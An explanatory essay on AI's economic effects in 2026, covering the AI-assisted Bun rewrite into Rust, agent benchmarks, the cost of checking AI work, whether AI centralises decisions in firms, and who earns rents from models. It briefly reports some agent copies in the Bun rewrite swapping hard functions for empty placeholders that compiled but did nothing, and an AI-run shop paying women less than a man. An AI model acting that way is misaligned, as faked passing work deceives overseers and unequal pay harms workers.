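The best-documented AI adaptation of 2026 was the translation of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing Bun to crash. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), says that translating its 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and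 that they would never have done it. In May 2026 he translated it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

He first spent three hours working with the model on a guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Then he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each copy of the model that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

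Even so, the first full run failed within about two minutes because the copies were undoing one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile (pass the language's basic checks), some copies replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Both times he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He merged the new version once it had passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. On one platform, these tests made almost 1.4 million checks.

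The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that this is roughly one engineer's base salary for a year at a mid-tier American company. Three such engineers would have cost about half a million dollars, so the agents cut the cost by perhaps two-thirds, not counting Sumner's own time. They also cut the duration by a factor of more than 30. The time saved probably mattered more than the money. Sumner had ruled out a manual translation because it would have meant a year without improvements for users.

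Gergely thinks others could do the same if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on an uncertain result. Few small firms have any of these. Bun's tests defined correct behaviour before the agents started, whereas the pump firm would have to judge the results by old invoices and the foreman's opinion. Even Bun's tests missed things, and Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since repaired. One arose because Rust drops a certain kind of check from the finished program, and this check contained a step the program needed.

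The case also suggests that customers can leave suppliers more easily. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), observed that programming languages used to lock projects in, but that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Business software locks customers in through old data and connectors, but agents can convert the data and rewrite the connectors too. A supplier that has kept its customers mainly because leaving was painful has reason to worry that they will leave.

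### How much agents finish alone

The Remote Labor Index is closer to everyday commercial work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

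The value of a 41 per cent success rate depends on how much it costs to tell good work from bad. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project and an agent's attempt costs $20. The client tries the agent first, checks the result, and hires the freelancer if it isn't good enough. At the 2025 success rate, the attempt saves an average of $25 in freelancer's fees, so the client gains only if checking costs less than $5. At the 2026 rate, it saves $413, and the client can spend up to $393 on checking. In about a year, agents' work went from hardly worth checking to something many clients could afford to check. But the client still needs someone who can spot the 59 per cent of projects that fall short. Freelance projects also usually come with a brief and the right files, which most workplaces can't provide.

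Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has some of the best agents and some of the most capable people to supervise them. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that parts of AI research were becoming automatic, but that humans remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. The news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the report's figures. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human, and people reviewed every change before release.

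The human contribution to the 88 per cent of changes may have been one corrected line or a decision about what the change was for, so the figure is not a failure rate. It also fell between April and September, as the share of changes that staff handed over to agents completely rose from 7.5 to 11.9 per cent. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that, at the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the recent leap in its models' abilities to AI's help in building its successors. His claim is in some tension with the October finding on acceleration, but it doesn't contradict the figure for code changes.

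Engineers working with AI agents can be much faster than engineers alone. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that such a team had completed one particularly complex code migration six times faster than engineers could have a year earlier (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). Pichai chose the example, so it is presumably one of the better ones.

### When the model's developer sells the software

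A frontier developer can sell access to its model and let software companies adapt it, or it can sell a finished product itself. Developers already do both in tools for programmers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and now owns the model, the product and Bun, an important component that Claude Code runs on. OpenCode, a competing tool, also runs on Bun, but Anthropic would find it hard to use Bun against OpenCode because Bun's code is open and anyone can copy it.

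Ownership also brought early access. Sumner translated Bun with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 that other software makers could not yet use. Outside firms can also lose access. Gergely reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time in 2026. Even a company with a good product built around the model could have done nothing about that.

Owning a leading model doesn't guarantee that the software built on it will succeed. Some teams at Google DeepMind have had permission to use Claude Code alongside Google's own models, which Jacobs says caused friction among employees over tools and strategy. A developer that can't be sure its own programmers will choose its tools has little reason to assume that tax advisers elsewhere will.

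In tax, payroll or hospital records, an AI developer would already have paid for most of its core and could adapt it at low cost. It would lack the trade's records, licences and trust. It could buy a company that had them, or place its own engineers with a few large clients to learn the trade. Fitting the system to the first hospital would be expensive, but the engineers could reuse connectors and tests at the second. Established software companies could then lose sales of simple products as customers build their own, and lose sales of complicated products to AI developers. Their records and their willingness to accept responsibility would protect them for some time.

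### Building, adopting and checking

Three accounts of what happens next differ on where the main obstacle lies. Drexler's, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is the most optimistic about speed. He calls what AI provides "implementation capacity" and expects it to speed up every stage of a project, from the first design to later changes, and to get round obstacles by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations. On this view, it hardly matters if the pump firm is slow to modernise, because a new company built around agents will take its clients.

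The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to set the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to change the world. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its development into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and institutions adopt those products. The law review blog Jotwell illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on the model, and the law firms that have to be persuaded to use the tool. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan puts extreme personalisation, which would include software made for twelve fitters, in the last stage.

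Evidence from software companies supports only part of this. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 such companies from 2021 to March 2026. By the end, 95 per cent of the companies had introduced coding agents, which is very fast for a technology that barely existed a few years earlier. The amount of code then rose by 30 per cent on average, but the rate at which the companies completed planned tasks and product features showed no statistically significant change. Programmers are also used to new tools, so hospitals and tax offices will probably take longer to adopt AI and get more finished work out of it.

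Individuals report larger benefits. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. They estimated that it had multiplied their speed by 3. These are self-reports, and METR expects estimates of speed to overstate the gain in value. Even if the estimates are right, one person's faster work can create a backlog for whoever handles it next.

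Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. They argue that early AI products succeeded with chat, pictures and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take longer to check, so human checking becomes the bottleneck.

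Chen and Stratton found something similar. After agents arrived, the average time to accept a submitted code change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and companies put 14 per cent more of their staff on reviewing. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a similar pattern in a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent and proposed changes by 65 per cent, but software releases by only 20 per cent.

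However, the amount of human checking is less fixed than Catalini and colleagues suggest. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers had to check AI-written code line by line, but nobody did that with all of Bun's roughly one million lines of new code. Sumner read a lot of it, but he mainly checked that the reviewing copies were catching mistakes and that the tests were actually running. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Bun had some protection because its makers had already used its tests on the old version for years.

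Companies can also remove the bottleneck by checking less. A survey by Google's DORA research group found that AI coding tools no longer delayed the delivery of software but still made it less stable, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. This is consistent with companies releasing work they had not properly examined. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will do this, since a company gets the savings from skipping a check while its customers bear much of the risk.

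Better technology could reduce the work of checking without making it less careful. Drexler expects models to produce code together with mathematical proofs, verifiable by computer, that the code meets its specification. A proof can't establish that the specification was what the pump firm wanted, but it would leave people with much less to examine. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes. If an agent always fails on the same kind of invoice, staff can check only those invoices, whereas if it fails just as often but at random, they have to check them all.

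Of the three accounts, the one about checking fits the 2026 evidence best. Drexler's account already describes work with good automatic tests fairly well, such as Bun's translation, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that buying a tool changes an organisation less than its managers hope. Chen and Stratton's data stop in March 2026, before the release of the model that translated Bun, so the bottleneck may have eased since. Even slow change could be harmful, because a supplier could still win a trade over fifteen years. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a gradual transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

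In the cost formula, *a* therefore includes both the cost of building the fitted system and the cost of checking it. Agents have cut the cost of building much more than the cost of checking. As long as checking stays expensive, suppliers with many similar customers have an advantage, because they can test a connector to a popular accounting program once and install it a thousand times. If checking becomes cheap, more firms can safely build their own systems. Good tests may then be worth more than good code, and a supplier that keeps its tests private will be harder to replace than one that lets any customer's agent run them.

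## Does AI move decisions from local experts to headquarters?

Economists have long had a good argument for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Hayek made it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he argued against the idea that a planning board could run a whole economy. He accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said it could not have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. A shipper can make a living from knowing about the steamer, but only if he acts before it leaves.

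Hayek saw several reasons why local people cannot simply send such facts to the centre. Statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Facts also go out of date. Hayek thought economic problems arise only from change, because if nothing changed, a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it. Finally, people can often use what they know only if they are free to act on it. An estate agent who rings a homeowner on a hunch may find a house for sale that isn't in any record.

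People on the spot also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and its users cut back, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

AI weakens the point about statistics the most, because a chain of cafés can store every sale separately instead of adding them up, and a model can search all of them. Delay is harder to remove. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), a wider snapshot of a network helps a centre coordinate, but it is older when it arrives. A headquarters that waits for figures from every café has older information than a manager who can see the queue.

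### Why ownership affects effort

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a model of a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The model develops Brynjolfsson and Benzell's earlier concern that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority (*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, 2018).

The model starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A contract can oblige a manager to open at seven, but it can't oblige her to work out what her neighbourhood will want to eat next spring. Headquarters also does things that no contract can specify, such as improving the way it plans. Events happen in this order:

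1. The three parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each decides how much effort to invest, and bears the cost of it.
3. The cafés earn money, and the parties divide it according to what each of them contributes.

Ownership matters because it affects how the parties divide the money in the third step. A manager who owns her café could leave the chain and run it alone, so learning her customers' tastes raises both the chain's income and what she could earn on her own, which strengthens her bargaining position. If headquarters owns the café, she can leave only with what she knows, which is worth nothing in this model without a café to use it in. She foresees this and puts less effort into learning.

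The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, effort that would add $100 without that coordination adds $150, perhaps because the other café can also use what she has learned. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the original $100 that she could earn running her café without headquarters. If α is 0.1, she could earn $10.

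The model divides the money using the Shapley value. Each party is paid the average of what it adds when the parties join the business one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. In three of the orders the manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because the managers can't work together without headquarters. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there. In the other two she joins last, and her effort adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés.

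Leaving out those last two orders, effort worth $100 brings the manager these amounts when λ is 1.5 and α is 0.1:

| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Only the managers can hold local knowledge | $100/6 = $16.67 | $100/6 + $10/2 = $21.67 |
| Headquarters can hold local knowledge | $150/6 = $25.00 | $100/6 + $10/2 = $21.67 |

The top row shows Hayek's case, in which local knowledge is inalienable. Headquarters may own the second café, but it can't run it without the second manager's knowledge, so owning both cafés brings no coordination gain until both managers have joined. Central ownership takes away each manager's fallback and gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, so local ownership always produces more in total.

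The bottom row shows what happens once software has captured the managers' knowledge. Headquarters can now own the cafés together with the knowledge needed to run them. Central ownership always strengthens its own reasons to invest, and it also strengthens the managers' reasons if

λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.1, the threshold is 1.3, so the chain's λ of 1.5 meets it. Because each party keeps only part of what its effort earns, each would otherwise do too little. An arrangement that gets more effort from all of them therefore raises the total. But if a manager could earn $20 of the $100 alone, α would be 0.2, the threshold would rise to 1.6, and the chain would no longer meet it.

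### A hundred cafés

Even a headquarters that can obtain all the local knowledge may be unable to use it. People can attend to only so much at once, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. They therefore extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. Central ownership produces more in total if the cafés are alike and

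λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose the chain has 100 cafés, with λ still 1.5 and α still 0.1. If headquarters can process 50 of them, the threshold is about 2.2, well above λ. If it can process all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.1. The chain meets the condition once headquarters can process 74 cafés.

AI therefore favours headquarters by making local knowledge transferable and by raising K. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025, a model could already take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in much larger collections.

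These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A chain that doesn't meet one of them might still produce more under central ownership, for example if headquarters' own investments were unusually valuable. The formula also assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or all hundred, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

The conditions also compare only the total, and say nothing about who receives it. Here are some invented annual figures for the two-café chain, ignoring the cost of everyone's effort:

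| Thousands of dollars | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Earned by all three together | 300 | 330 |
| Earned by headquarters and one manager | 120 | 180 |
| Earned by one manager alone | 12 | 0 |
| Earned by headquarters alone | 0 | 60 |
| **Share of each manager** | **86** | **70** |
| **Share of headquarters** | **128** | **190** |

A manager who owns her café receives (300 − 120)/3 + 120/6 + 12/2 = 86, or $86,000. Under central ownership, the chain receives $30,000 more and each manager $16,000 less. A manager's share shrinks as the amount headquarters can earn without her grows.

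In the model, the parties choose the owner together, so headquarters would have to offer each manager at least $16,000 a year to agree. Real chains often already own the cafés and employ the managers, so they may be able to start recording local knowledge without paying for the managers' consent.

### Cookies, superstores and the share of the big four

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best example of a headquarters taking over local decisions dates from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a computer system to prescribe when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples, and which cookies it should promote. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

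Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas. Managers there could then see the sales of each product in each store, and they, rather than store managers, decided what every branch would stock and how much. *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores* (Stroh, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, a platform the discount chain uses to manage ordering schedules, delivery times and suppliers.

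Broader figures show a similar pattern. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. Across the economy, companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, more in sales than in staff.

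Nearly all of this evidence predates capable general-purpose AI, so it can't show what such AI does. It shows that computers could centralise decisions when the work was simple enough to reduce to rules, and baking cookies to a forecast is much simpler than treating patients. The market figures are also indirect evidence, because a chain can gain market share by opening branches in new towns without reducing its branch managers' freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

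### What has happened to managers' autonomy

Better evidence comes from studies of who makes the decisions. In *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, Labro, Lang and Omartian used US Census data from 2010 and 2015 to study predictive analytics (using data to forecast things such as demand) in more than 25,000 factories. Headquarters decided which data to gather, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model would predict this, but the data are too old to cover general-purpose AI.

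In Switzerland, by contrast, Lehmann (2026) found in *HR analytics* that organisations that analysed data about their staff delegated more decisions, both everyday and strategic, than others did. Lehmann explains that theory can't predict which way decisions will move, because such analysis can give headquarters information that only the local manager used to have, but can also give the manager information she lacked. And if headquarters can see whether she is doing her job well, it can trust her with more decisions.

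Neither study was an experiment, and Swiss organisations that already trusted their staff may have used the data differently from American manufacturers that didn't. But the two results together make it hard to believe that better data always moves decisions in the same direction.

Managers mostly welcome the technology. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries, first published in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The survey covers software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, some of which does not use AI. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions,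 partly by giving them more autonomy.

A middle manager's autonomy can grow at the expense of the people below. Software that allocates shifts may save a manager from consulting her boss, but it may also leave her staff with nobody to negotiate their shifts with. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that, as a firm centralises its AI, autonomy will fall in most jobs except those that involve managing the AI. The OECD survey could not confirm this prediction because it asked managers and not their staff.

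Local experts can also keep the right to decide but stop using it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever determines the outcome. A store manager may be allowed to change the orders that software recommends, but if she has to justify every change and no one questions her for accepting the recommendations, she will soon accept nearly all of them. In the OECD survey, 28 per cent of the managers who used such tools worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

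A start-up, Andon Labs, went much further in early 2026, when it put an AI agent in charge of Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, with human employees and a budget of $100,000. The agent set the prices and opening hours, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, according to SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right—and Where It Falls Dangerously Short*. It also failed to schedule an employee for opening day, and paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man.

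Later the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Моримух describes how this happened in *ШІ-менеджер у Сан-Франциско вперше звільнив людину*, a Ukrainian summary of a Time story. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, had written rules for the shop, but they had dropped out of its limited working memory. It overlooked the lateness until a person at Andon Labs asked it to find and reread the rules. It then recommended only a formal warning. The agent decided to dismiss the employee after the person told it about earlier spoken conversations with him and asked whether he was still suitable for the job.

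In the terms of the café model, K was too small for even one shop, and an important piece of local knowledge existed only in people's memories. The agent had formal authority, but the person who chose what to remind it of had much of the real authority. Larger working memories and better records would fix both problems, but Andon Labs could still step in whenever it liked. One experimental shop can't show how AI management will work elsewhere.

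Local managers may also slow the shift of decisions to headquarters. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain were randomly assigned to videos about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or neither. Those who saw the displacement video planned to adopt much less AI and to argue for it less. Headquarters may therefore have trouble using AI to take over managers' decisions if it needs their cooperation to install the system.

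### Know-how that flows outward

Goldfarb thinks AI could also spread know-how from headquarters to local managers. He points out that a franchise's manual already covers most of the local manager's work, so the cafés may hold less tacit knowledge than the model assumes. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, plan stock and analyse customers, which only large companies could do before.

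He adds that AI can give one person the abilities of a department. In one experiment he cites, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this prediction as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb points out that it could equally mean individuals will be able to compete with large corporations.

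Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also have the opposite effect, because local ownership may become feasible where it wasn't before if headquarters' own knowledge can move to the periphery. But they expect central ownership to remain more attractive where the sites depend heavily on one another. In slides for a 2025 workshop, they gave a different reply to the idea that AI empowers the periphery, citing evidence that single AI agents outperform complicated teams of agents. That reply is weak, because a restaurant owner can run a single good agent as easily as a headquarters can.

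In the model, know-how that flows outward raises α, because a manager can do more alone. In the chain with two cafés and a λ of 1.5, the condition for centralising fails once α rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. In the chain with 100 cafés, all of which headquarters can process, α would have to reach about 0.49. Centralising could therefore survive much more local empowerment in a large chain with capable systems than in a small one. Nothing in the model suggests that α will stay fixed while λ and K rise, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer little evidence on how fast each will change.

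Goldfarb's case also depends on AI reaching ordinary people quickly. He notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than computers or the internet. Later data partly support him. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that AI enters American firms from the top and from the bottom, and that workers sometimes use it where their firm has not adopted it. An employee with her own subscription can become more capable without headquarters' permission, though she may need that permission to act on what she learns.

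Wide access to AI has not yet led to equal use. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, drew on surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. By early 2026, a little over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among employees who managed nobody. This gap doesn't prove that leaders are gaining authority, since they may use AI more because their jobs involve more writing and analysis.

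Access to a model also does not give a franchisee everything headquarters has. The franchisee can get excellent general advice on pricing, but the chain still holds the other cafés' sales records, the trademark and the supplier contracts. Goldfarb suggests that online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify can combine central coordination with independent decisions. Millions of small sellers use these platforms' tools while running their own businesses and choosing what to sell, but the platform can still decide the terms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that whoever is at the centre of a network can threaten to shut a member out of all of it, while a single member can withhold only its own assets.

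### Where local decisions would survive

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if AI can do all cognitive work. Rovers on Mars have to act by themselves because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, and trading systems benefit from being close to the market. No one can foresee every situation, so even AI agents may need the right to act without asking. Periods of turbulence also favour local decisions, which is consistent with Hayek's views.

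Law can keep decisions local too. Doctors, pilots and engineers need licences, and the licensing rules can require a person to stay in charge. People may also want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that the exceptions will make up a shrinking share of the economy as communication and AI improve. This seems right for exceptions that rest on technical limits, but a licensing rule stays in force until someone repeals it, even if AI improves.

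The number of people or AI agents that a firm can usefully coordinate sets another limit. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to work with others. In their worked example, the best size for a firm is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average ability of its members to coordinate. At 0.75, which they assign to an ordinary human worker, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c reaches 1, coordination no longer limits the firm at all, and only the size of the market can. The numbers are illustrative and Imas and colleagues don't offer them as forecasts, but they show how a small improvement near the threshold could change an industry suddenly.

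If AI agents become more competent but no better at coordinating, they don't have this effect, and they may make firms smaller because one manager can do more with a few agents. Imas and colleagues think this describes the present, with leaner start-ups, flatter organisations and no large effect on market structure. In tests from 2025, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information when passing work to one another. The translation of Bun showed that agents have improved since then, but it also needed a person to stop the agents undoing one another's work.

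Easier coordination doesn't necessarily benefit a headquarters, however. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that 100 cafés dealing directly with one another would need 9,900 links, counting each direction separately, while a hub needs only 100. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) use similar arithmetic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the hub can be a shared technical standard that lets independent specialists' AI agents work together, much as prices coordinated Hayek's users of tin. Large firms would then break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly, because specialists can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

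Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds such systems, so they have an interest in this outcome. They also acknowledge that control will move back to the centre if checking the combined work of many specialists becomes too expensive, if one company gains control of the standard, or if the law places all liability on a single firm.

### What would decide the matter

The answer will probably differ between trades. Cafés with the same menu and suppliers gain a lot from coordination, so λ is high, and their tills already record much of what a manager knows. Two divorce lawyers in different towns gain much less, because one client's case has little to do with another's. AI might let a large legal company employ both, but the company would have less reason to make their decisions. Hospitals fall in between, since they benefit from pooling records and sharing beds but also need someone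 at the bedside who can act at once.

Within a trade, much will depend on what local people can take with them. A café manager's α rises much more if she can buy a good model and also keep her own sales history than if the chain keeps the records and she has only the model.

None of the studies of firms described here compares who could set prices, hire staff or order stock before and after the same firm adopted a general-purpose model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether AI adoption shifts authority within firms. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) describes useful measurements for testing a related prediction, that AI will at first let each manager supervise more people. Researchers would record how many decisions each supervisor makes, and how long each decision takes to review, before and after the firm automates routine work. They would also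 have to account for firms giving the hardest work to their best supervisors. To learn about authority as well as workload, they could count how often local staff overrule the system and how often headquarters lets their decisions stand.

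## Who profits when know-how can be copied?

The company that controls decisions may not profit most from them. A café chain could run every branch from headquarters and still pay most of its savings to its AI supplier. Economists would look for whoever earns a rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring a resource into use. A resource earns a rent when it is scarce or when someone controls access to it. Know-how that anyone could copy for free would earn no rent, so those who profit have to own something that others need and can't easily get.

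### Four ways to divide a saving

Suppose a client pays a tax firm $400 for a return. Of this, $300 covers the adviser's time and $100 covers the office and other expenses. The firm then buys access to a model that prepares the return, so the adviser only has to check it. Her time now costs $40, and the chips and electricity cost $10. Work that used to cost $300 now costs $50, and someone gets the $250 difference.

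| Who could get the $250 | What would have to be scarce | How they would collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models | A model good enough for the job | Charge the tax firm up to $260 per return |
| Owners of chips and data centres | Computing capacity | Charge developers far more than $10 to run the model |
| Firms that use AI | Clients, licences or records that competitors lack | Keep charging the client $400 |
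| Customers | Nothing | Pay $150 |

Customers get the saving only if competition stops everyone else from keeping it. Tax firms would struggle to keep it for long if they could all buy the same model, because one would cut its price to attract clients and the others would have to follow. To avoid this, a firm needs something the model doesn't supply. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer whose own records of machinery, quality and supply chains make a general model much more useful to it. Getting a model early also helps. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley access to GPT-4 while their competitors had to wait.

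### Why a few developers might dominate

Developers pay the huge fixed cost of training a model before it has any customers, while answering one more question costs them very little. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Spending on computing for leading systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that growth continued, the computing to train a leading system would cost about $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra expect growth to slow eventually, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

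Fierce competition can make these costs harder to recover. When several companies sell nearly the same thing, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price only just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI developers were close to it in 2024. Customers do well out of it, but nobody earns back the cost of training. The number of developers that can survive is at most

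M / F

where M is what all customers together pay in a year above the cost of running the models, and F is what each developer has to spend in a year to keep up. If M is $200 billion and F is $40 billion, the market can support five developers. If F then triples every year while M only doubles, it can support three after one year and two after another. If M triples as well, all five can stay. Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster.

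Competition among AI developers has been compared to that among online platforms in the early 2000s, which often lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. Some smaller AI developers have already effectively given up their independence. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai.

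Data from users could also help whoever is ahead, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars. But Korinek and Vipra note that such data is not the main source of improvement in general-purpose models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company that has fallen behind can catch up if the value of extra data drops quickly enough. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans distinguishes the data developers use to train a model from the data customers later feed into it. A new tax service needs many past returns to enter the market. After that, it needs each client's current records, which the client can usually also give to a competitor.

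Customers' habits also protect developers. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, whose products ran on the same OpenAI models, had 30 per cent. Google had 7 per cent. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. People who pay a flat monthly subscription have little reason to pay for another, and businesses that change models have to rewrite the code that connects their software to them, though agents now make that easier.

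### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer doesn't have to sell its best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expects companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems remain in service. The obvious use is AI research, because researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have. A company with a better internal model could build the next one faster and pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra describe the same feedback loop, but point out that it works only if progress doesn't become too much harder.

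There is some evidence that the loop has begun, including the Google DeepMind chief's statement that AI had helped produce his laboratory's recent gains. But judging by released models, no developer has yet used the loop to get far ahead of the others. Outsiders can't easily compare unreleased models.

Withholding a model is expensive when competitors have similar ones. If one developer kept its tax model to itself while another sold one nearly as good, the first would lose customers' fees and gain little. It would have a better reason to withhold the model if it were far ahead, or if it had too few chips to serve customers and do research at the same time.

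Developers can also sell a model selectively. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI restricted it to approved security customers. There are good safety reasons for the restriction, since criminals could use the same ability, but it also lets OpenAI decide which security companies can offer their clients the best tool.

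### Close rivals and falling prices

The top-ranked released model changes often. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October 2026, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

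New entrants can also reach the top group if they have enough money. Elon Musk's xAI did so within 17 months of its founding in 2023.

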